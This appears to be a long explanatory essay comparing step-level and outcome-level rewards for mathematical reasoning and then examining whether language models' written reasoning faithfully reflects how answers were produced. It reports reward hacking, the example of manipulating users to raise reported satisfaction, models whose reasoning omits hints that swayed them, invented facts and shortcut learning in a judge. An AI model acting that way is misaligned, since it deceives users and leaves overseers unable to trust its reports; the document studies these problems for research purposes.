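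In their most outcome-based approach, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, whatever the steps looked like, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. In the most process-based approach, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written out step by step. (This is process supervision in a broad sense, since nobody graded the model's own steps.)

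Each model then answered new problems by majority vote over 96 attempts. Their error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the answer-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. But when human raters read the steps of 200 correct answers from each model, they found a faulty step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. The answer-trained model was therefore right with sound steps about 61% of the time (0.765 × 0.802), and the imitator about 69%.

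The raters often disagreed about what was faulty. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the figures are 7.9% and, for the imitator, 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%. The imitator does better either way, but the exact percentages don't mean much because they depend so heavily on how mistakes are counted.

The researchers chose one of the answer-trained model's solutions because it was bad. The problem was to work out how many face masks a man called Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied 3 by 2 and correctly got 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12.

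The answer and the multiplication are right, but the sentence meant to justify the multiplication is nonsense. Outcome supervision gives the solution full marks, so further training with it won't correct the sentence. Elsewhere in the study, Uesato and colleagues labelled every step before the first major mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onwards as incorrect. Under those rules, the solution would get credit only for the 6 masks a day.

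Results changed a good deal when the researchers added reward models:

| Training | Method of choosing an answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
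| Imitating human steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The process reward model learned from human labels on the steps of 1,560 solutions, yet it did little better than the outcome reward model at picking sound solutions for the imitator. More surprisingly, only 5.5% of the right answers from the model in the last row contained a faulty step, even though it had no human solutions to learn from apart from five worked examples in its prompt, and nobody labelled its steps. This model differs from the one in the third row mainly because its training favoured solutions that an outcome reward model scored highly, whereas the other model's training accepted any solution with the right answer.

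### What the outcome reward model had learned

Uesato and colleagues think the outcome reward model learned to check steps, even though it was trained on outcome labels. On 913 steps labelled by humans, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer to compare with the one given.

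Part of the gap may come simply from how partial solutions are labeled. Suppose a solution goes wrong at step five. Its first four steps then have the step label "correct" but the outcome label "incorrect", because the final answer is wrong. A reward model scoring only those four steps cannot predict the mistake, so it will probably give them a high score, which agrees with the step label and disagrees with the outcome label.

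Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be special, because a wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer. As a made-up example, suppose a model reasons soundly on 70% of questions and gets all of those right. If the answer can be any whole number, faulty reasoning might hit the right one 5% of the time, so only about 2% of right answers would come from faulty reasoning (1.5 out of 71.5). If the answer is a verdict on a pair of drugs, with only two possible values, faulty reasoning might be right half the time, and about 18% of right answers would come from it (15 out of 85). A reward model that learned from drug verdicts would therefore gain much less by checking the steps than one that learned from maths answers.

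In some fields, bad steps can even improve the measured result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of manipulating users, which may increase the satisfaction they report.

The researchers did find one practical benefit of sounder steps. When they let the models decline the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the imitator's error rate fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the process reward model, while the answer-trained model's fell only about threefold. Perhaps a reward model that relies on the steps gives better confidence estimates when most of the steps make sense, though the researchers say this needs more study. For someone deciding which answers to believe, this benefit could matter more than a small gain in overall accuracy.

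### Step labels on a larger scale

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Human labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To avoid wasting the labelers' time on obvious errors, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, so each had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

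The researchers then tested the finished reward models on 500 problems. Each model ranked many solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked the final answer of the top-ranked solution. The process reward model's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions grew.

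This wasn't a fair test of the two kinds of supervision, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model had over ten times as many, but most of the solutions with step labels had been picked because they looked convincing and were wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their best process reward model to label the solutions instead. They then trained three series of much smaller reward models on identical solutions. One series learned from the large model's labels for each step, another from its labels for whole solutions, and the third from a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution labels also did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, probably because the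 large model rejected solutions like Tyrion's, where the answer is right but the reasoning isn't.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to step labels giving more information than outcome labels. If a twenty-step solution has a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. On hard problems almost every solution contains a mistake, so the outcome label adds little. Step labels would show that the first six steps were correct and the seventh was not.

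The process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote. The exams came out after the model's training data had been collected. The outcome reward model did worse than majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and beat it overall only because of a set of competition problems.

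OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented these results as good news for safety. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI said process supervision has a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", because it improves performance and also trains the model to reason in ways that people endorse. It added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

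The experiments support the first half of that claim better than the second. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they didn't measure how many had sound steps. They also didn't change the model that wrote the solutions, so the study can't show how step rewards would affect its reasoning. They found that step labels make a reward model better at picking right answers. A reliabilist would accept this as a reason to use step labels, but it is a reason based on how often the chosen answers are right.

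Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to scale. In the Lightman data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and did better only with more labels. The scale explanation seems plausible, although the two studies also used different problems and models.

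### Step labels made from answers

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps automatically, and Luo and colleagues later made it more efficient. To label a step, a program keeps the solution up to that point and has a language model finish it several times. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the known right answer:

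cₜ = (continuations from step t with the right answer) / (all continuations from step t)

If two out of three continuations succeed, the step scores 0.67. Developers can use this number directly as a "soft" label, or they can use a "hard" label, which counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

Checking every step this way takes a lot of computing, so Luo and colleagues use binary search to find the first mistake. If some continuation from the middle of a solution reaches the correct answer, the mistake is presumably in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. A sixteen-step solution then needs about four rounds of checking instead of sixteen. They collected more than 1.5 million labels without human labellers, though they still needed problems with known answers. When their reward model weighted the votes of 64 solutions from Google's Gemini Pro,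 accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 69.4%, compared with 67.2% for a plain majority vote, so the reward model itself added about two percentage points. The paper highlights the larger improvement from 51%, Gemini Pro's accuracy without voting.

These labels can mark a faulty step as correct if the model recovers from it, and a correct step as faulty if the model can't finish the problem. In Tyrion's case, a model that continues from "there are 2 days in a day" will quite likely multiply by 2 and reach 12, so the faulty step gets labeled correct. With eight continuations and hard labels, a faulty step from which the model succeeds 20% of the time will count as correct 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A correct step from which it succeeds only 5% of the time will count as faulty 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The same step can also get a different label when a stronger model writes the continuations.

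Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore say that this method trains a "value model", which predicts success from the current position. It measures how useful a step is, not whether it is valid. People call the result process supervision because each step gets its own score, but each score summarizes final answers.

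Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used two tests to compare three sources of step labels. In one, ProcessBench, a reward model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one. The score (F1) combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero. In the other test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the researchers check whether the final answer is correct.

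| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the wrong step (F1) | Picking a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Success of continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Human labels were best for finding mistakes, even with the least data, and continuation labels were best for picking answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models in roughly the way that column does, but that measure alone would have missed the large differences in the ability to check steps.

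Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the last step, where the solution states its answer. Those models had come to partly score outcomes instead of reasoning. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept a training example only if the continuations and a language model acting as judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, and the model trained on the rest found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the data with the judge's labels alone.

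Automatic labels can be made without using answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called FOVER that finds the errors in each step with formal verification tools, programs that check logic mechanically. These labels measure validity, but only for reasoning that someone can translate into a formal language.

### DeepSeek drops the step rewards

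DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided that it didn't need step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that learned mathematics, programming and logic from two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and one for setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

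DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks partly because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the reasoning behind several research projects, lists two more reasons from DeepSeek's report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

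Those two reasons are specific to rewarding steps, but reward hacking is a concern with any learned reward model. For this reason, DeepSeek also ruled out learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the training stage that included them, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Training against a reward model is riskier because, over thousands of rounds, the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

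DeepSeek also suspected that making the model reason as people do would limit it, so it did not reward the content of the reasoning. The resulting reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse, a small alignment tax.

R1-Zero's scores show that rewarding correct answers can make a model very accurate where a program can check them, but not how many of its right answers contain a faulty step like Tyrion's. Checking final answers is no use for proofs, so DeepSeek later trained a verifier to judge whole proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2.

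### What totals can reveal

If outcome labels carry so much less information than step labels, it is odd that they work so well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each step has a true reward and that an outcome label reveals only the total:

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

H is the number of steps, s is the situation at a given step, and a is what the model does in it. The method finds the step rewards whose totals best fit those in the data, then trains the model as if they were the real rewards. With enough overlapping solutions, this works like solving simultaneous equations. If a solution made of steps A and B totals 0.5, and one made of A and C totals 0.3, then B is worth 0.2 more than C.

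Their main theorem limits how wrong the estimated rewards can be about the average total that any new way of behaving would earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of solutions in the data and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new behaviour takes some step in some situation and how often the old data contain it. Learning from step rewards also requires good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that depend on the number of steps. If step labels do better in practice, they argue, the training algorithms are probably to blame.

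The theorem assumes that the data were collected in advance, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the step taken. Language models can meet this last condition if the "situation" includes all the text so far, but then two different solutions almost never pass through the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss a related training method, that covering each step then essentially means covering whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the 20 choices in a solution, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, so the bound still holds but may guarantee very little.

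Even where the bound is tight, it concerns total reward and doesn't show whether each step is sound. In the example above, A, B and C could be worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0, or 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Both sets of values fit the data and favour B over C, so either is enough for maximising the total, but judging whether A is a good step requires knowing which set is right.

Applying the theorem to sound reasoning raises a further difficulty. If the step rewards measured validity, the total would count the valid steps, and the solution about Tyrion would lose marks. In practice, the outcome label usually comes from checking the final answer, so the Tyrion solution gets full marks. The step rewards that the method recovers then add up to a score for whether the final answer is right, and a step can be false without lowering them.

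Jia and colleagues also proved that it can be a mistake to reward each step in training with the model's chance of success after that step, which is close to what the continuation method estimates. Suppose a model can start a problem in two ways. After a safe start, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next. After a bold start, it succeeds only 10% of the time, because it usually misses the one next step that always works. Adding the rewards for both steps gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the safe route and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the bold route with the right next step. Training on these rewards would favour the safe route, even though the bold one could succeed every time.

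The fix is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. If the model initially chooses each route half the time, its chance of success starts at 35%. The safe route then earns 0.25 and the bold one 0.65, which ranks them correctly. These rewards still measure progress towards a right answer, so a step can earn a high reward without being valid.

### Experiments from 2026

Two recent studies show that the type of reward does not reliably determine the quality of the reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with only half a billion weights on GSM8K. It got 63.73% of the test problems right when they rewarded its steps and 53.75% when they rewarded only its answers. This fits Lightman's view that step labels give more precise feedback, and a small model may need that more than a large one.

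The paper's abstract also says that step rewards made the steps more valid, but its own table shows the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. With so few questions, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, the result is believable because the researchers rewarded any step whose calculation matched one in a reference solution. "There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" would probably have earned full credit, because the reward ignored the words around the calculation. The step-rewarded model also wrote much longer solutions and often contradicted itself.

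A reward that was 90% for steps and 10% for answers did better on this measure, with 60% of solutions well formed and 61.1% of test answers right. Reversing the proportions lowered accuracy to 49.3%, worse than rewarding answers alone.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to check reasoning steps well without any step labels in the training data. In their method, TIPS, the model judges other models' solutions by writing out its reasoning, labeling every step, and then giving a verdict on whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and its step labels don't affect the reward.

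A judge with 4 billion weights scored 60.3 on ProcessBench before training and 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5, but it was built on an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning before scoring, so the labels explain only part of the difference. Fan and colleagues also made a fairer comparison using a 4-billion-weight model that doesn't reason at length. It scored 77.7 with TIPS and 61.7 with an improved version of continuation labels.

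TIPS seems to work for the reason that Uesato and colleagues suggested in 2022, which is that checking the steps is a good way to predict whether an answer is right. When Fan and colleagues had the judge give its labels without writing any reasoning first, training improved its step-checking by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. They also derived a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

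I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information in the written reasoning Z about the true step labels Y, beyond what was already in R, the judge's internal representation before writing. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the judge starts writing. The bound subtracts one term for the judge's error rate Pₑ and another for the uncertainty about D that would remain even if Y were known.

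For example, suppose half the solutions are right and the judge can't guess which before it writes anything. The first term is 1 bit. If the judge's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the correct steps would let someone predict the outcome with 95% accuracy, the third is about 0.29 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.29 = 0.24 bits of information about the steps. This doesn't guarantee that the judge's step labels are accurate, because the reasoning can contain information that the labels don't reflect.

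The bound also indicates that the method should fail when sound steps and right outcomes are only loosely connected, because the last term is then large and the bound guarantees nothing. Fan and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested TIPS on agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as web search. The same 4-billion-weight judge improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding an agent's first error. When an agent fails because it never looked something up, there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

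Even in mathematics, one older model's verdicts on solutions kept improving during training while its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. Someone who looked only at its verdicts would have thought training was going well.

Better step-checking also did little to improve final answers. When the 85.2-point judge picked the solution it rated best out of eight for each problem, it chose a right one 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before its training. The improvement would help a student who wants to know where a proof went wrong, but would make little difference to someone who only wants the answer.

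The meaning of "graded every step" matters a great deal to the clinic. If pharmacists read the steps and rejected false ones, the training at least discouraged false statements about how the drugs act. If a program instead scored each step by how often continuations from it reached the listed verdict, a false statement about warfarin could have scored highly whenever the right answer was "dangerous".

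## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was produced?

Suppose the clinic's pharmacists did read every step during training and rejected the false ones. When the program displays a warning about warfarin, it also explains that sulfamethoxazole slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin, so warfarin builds up and the patient bleeds more easily. This reasoning is all true, but the program may have given the warning for some other reason. Whether that matters depends on what the clinician wants to use the written reasoning for.

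### Argument or report

She could treat the paragraph as an argument and ask whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. A pharmacology textbook could help her check both. If the argument is sound, she has a good reason to believe the warning, even if the program produced it from a loose association between "warfarin" and warnings in general.

Or she could treat the paragraph as a report of what caused the answer. A colleague may already have noted in the patient's file that the drugs interact. If the program just repeated that note, its warning isn't a second opinion, and the agreement shouldn't make her more confident. Only this second use requires the paragraph to be faithful to the computation behind the answer.

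Written reasoning can be a good argument for an answer but a false report of how the answer was produced, as when the program writes out correct pharmacology that had no effect on its answer. If the program accurately reported "the note says they interact, so I will agree", the argument would be bad and the clinician would learn very little about the drugs, but she would learn what she needed to know about the program. In evidentialist terms, the argument is evidence about the drugs, while the report is higher-order evidence about how much to trust the warning.

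Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also separates faithfulness from plausibility and utility. Plausibility is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, and utility is whether it helps them do something. Plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people confidence they shouldn't have. In *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025), models answering medical questions sometimes gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced them. A doctor who used such an explanation to decide which test result to double-check could easily choose the wrong one.

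### Planting a hint

Researchers can't tell whether written reasoning is faithful just by reading it, so they change something and observe the effect. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts with several worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern.

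*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%. For many combinations of model and hint, the figure was below 20%.

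Given these numbers, the clinician can probably conclude little when the reasoning doesn't mention her colleague's note. Suppose such notes sway the program's answer 30% of the time, and its reasoning mentions their influence in 39% of those cases and never mentions it falsely. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note's influence, the chance that the note swayed the answer falls only from 30% to about 21% (0.183 out of 0.883).

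The percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model might write "the professor suggests B, but let me work it out", and then settle on B after weak reasoning. It has mentioned the hint but arguably denied its influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods of classifying such passages: a search for set phrases, the same search combined with a language model, and a separate language model acting as judge. Young argues that a single score misleads because it implies that faithfulness is an objective property of a model. That caution applies to *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's study of 12 models with publicly available weights. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that faithfulness in that study ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that a model's training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

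Zaman and Srivastava's more basic objection, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any paragraph about it must leave most of them out. On questions that take several reasoning steps, many of the passages that the hint test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other metrics, more than half of them in some models. Letting the models use more computation also made them mention the hints much more often.

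They are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But the hint test only counts cases in which the hint apparently changed the answer, and reasoning that omits the deciding factor will mislead someone judging whether to trust the answer. The test is good evidence that something can influence an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the steps the model did write were irrelevant.

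### Changing the steps

Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by altering them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model with 175 billion weights reason about multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

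In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

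The table gives results for five of the eight sets of questions. The two middle columns are roughly the average share of cases in which the answer changed, so zero would mean the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

| Questions | Cutting the reasoning short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
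| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning for algebra questions but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without reasoning. This dependence was only loosely related to how much the reasoning helped. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

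Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways that written reasoning could help other than through its meaning. The model did no better with rows of dots in place of the reasoning than with no reasoning at all, so the extra computing time was not enough by itself. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the choice of words didn't seem to contain hidden information that helped the model.

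Reasoning that makes no difference to the answer may still be an accurate report. An experienced pharmacist may recognise a dangerous pair of drugs instantly and then write down the mechanism, and her note could accurately describe the knowledge she used. But if the answer doesn't depend on the text, nothing ensures that the text is accurate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning "sufficient" if it contains the information needed for the answer, and "necessary" if the model uses it rather than taking a shortcut from the question to the answer. A reader can see that the paragraph about warfarin is sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

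### When the model has to write things down

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' written reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks. If that held generally, written reasoning would become a less accurate account of how answers were produced as models improved. But some tasks may take more steps than a model can do internally, and then it has to rely on intermediate results it writes down.

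*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests this with a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Four boxes contain the letters A, B, C and D, and the model must track them through a series of swaps, writing out the contents after each one. Xin replaces a correct arrangement with a wrong one and lets the model continue. For example, B, A, C, D after the first swap might become D, C, A, B. If the next instruction is to swap the last two boxes, a model that relies on the text will write D, C, B, A. A model that has tracked the letters internally could return to the true arrangement, B, A, D, C.

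The largest models tested, with up to 14 billion weights, followed the false arrangement through to the end almost every time. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% in the smallest models to 97–100% in the largest. Without written steps, the models that were good at the puzzle did no better than chance with four or more swaps. Their accuracy averaged 4.1%, compared with 4.2% for guessing among the 24 possible arrangements.

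Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more. But to count as following the edit, a model has to carry out all the remaining swaps correctly, which small models often can't do, so their low scores may reflect mistakes made after the edit. Xin tries to allow for this by looking only at problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. The trend remains, but a model can still go wrong after that point. A simpler and more convincing result is that no model returned to the true arrangement more than 6% of the time. There is therefore little sign that models of any size were keeping a separate, correct record internally.

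This fits with the earlier findings if a model's reliance on written steps depends on how hard it finds the task. On two-swap puzzles, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose with size from 9% to 58%, so larger models increasingly solve these puzzles without the text. A single question about warfarin is probably more like a two-swap puzzle, since a model can recall a well-known drug pair in one step. Working out a dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and six other drugs is more like the longer puzzles.

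The effect of training on this is less clear. Xin found almost no difference between models before and after post-training, except at one model size, where post-training had also made the model much better at the puzzle. However, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Xin switched off the models' longer "thinking" mode, so the puzzle results may not apply to models that reason at length.

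### Ordinary questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without artificially planting hints or altering steps. It used pairs of questions whose answers must be opposite. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the researchers' example it usually reasoned correctly about hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question, wrongly, in 126 of 200 attempts, reasoning that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

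Each of these answers might seem sensible on its own, but together they suggest that something other than the stated principle decided at least one of them.

The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models of the time. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much better on one question than on the other, leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and erred in the direction of that leaning on the question it did worse on. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a small thinking budget, had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. With a much larger budget it did slightly worse, because it sometimes invented facts to answer questions it had previously declined.

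Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, producing contradictory answers without any unstated reason behind them. They think the pattern is too systematic for that to be the whole explanation, since models would, for example, change a film's release date in whichever direction allowed the same answer. A bigger problem is that a model that always answers consistently passes this test even if the same unstated reason is behind every answer, so low rates of contradiction don't show that its reasoning is faithful. The researchers themselves call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

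Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead what explanations are good for. If a model's explanation is faithful, they argue, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, make yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a patient who differed in at most two respects, both with and without seeing its explanation for the original patient. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

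NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the results were similar when the predictors saw the model's written reasoning. The model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations of the same answer written by other models, even stronger ones. This is some evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

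Even the best explanations achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

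Prediction is a reasonable test of an explanation's usefulness, but it doesn't quite test what caused the answer. An explanation could mention age because the model used age, or because age is correlated with something else the model used. In both cases, the explanation would help predict the model's answers about typical patients. That may be enough for a clinician who wants to know when the model's advice would change, but it would not be enough for an unusual patient who doesn't fit the correlation.

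### Testing the tests

These methods measure different things, so researchers have tried to find out which ones detect faithfulness. This requires cases where they already know what produced the answer. In 2026, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva tested metrics against such cases and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. Even a metric that passed would be validated only on tasks where researchers can establish what produced the answer, and those are probably simpler than the tasks people care about.

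Another option is to ask people to label reasoning as faithful or not. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares metrics with human labels and concludes that the metrics fail where models give wrong answers, which is where a user would most want them to work. Human labels are a doubtful standard, though, because people reading a passage can't see the computation either. In this case, the benchmark's documentation and data were also inconsistent about what the label codes meant.

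Much of this research also concerns averages, whereas the clinician has one paragraph to assess. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to judge whether a particular piece of reasoning is faithful. Repeating the question may not settle whether it is, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

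### Four properties

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that people confuse four properties of written reasoning. Visibility means someone can see the reasoning. Mechanistic faithfulness means it reflects the model's internal computation. This requires the model to represent the content of a step internally and that representation to help cause the output. Mechanistic localizability means researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour. Behavioural monitorability means a given monitor, either a person or another model, can detect a property of interest in new cases better than a simple baseline can.

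Visibility is the easiest property to establish, but it doesn't imply any of the others. Li and colleagues ran two studies to show that evidence for one of the remaining properties doesn't establish another.

In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B checked code for security flaws. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with the step where it identified a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated step influenced the answer (p = 0.051).

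They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but the jury matched the human grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. With 59 cases, the difference is about six analyses, but the jury also fell below this baseline on the work of two larger models. Across all three models' analyses, it graded only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

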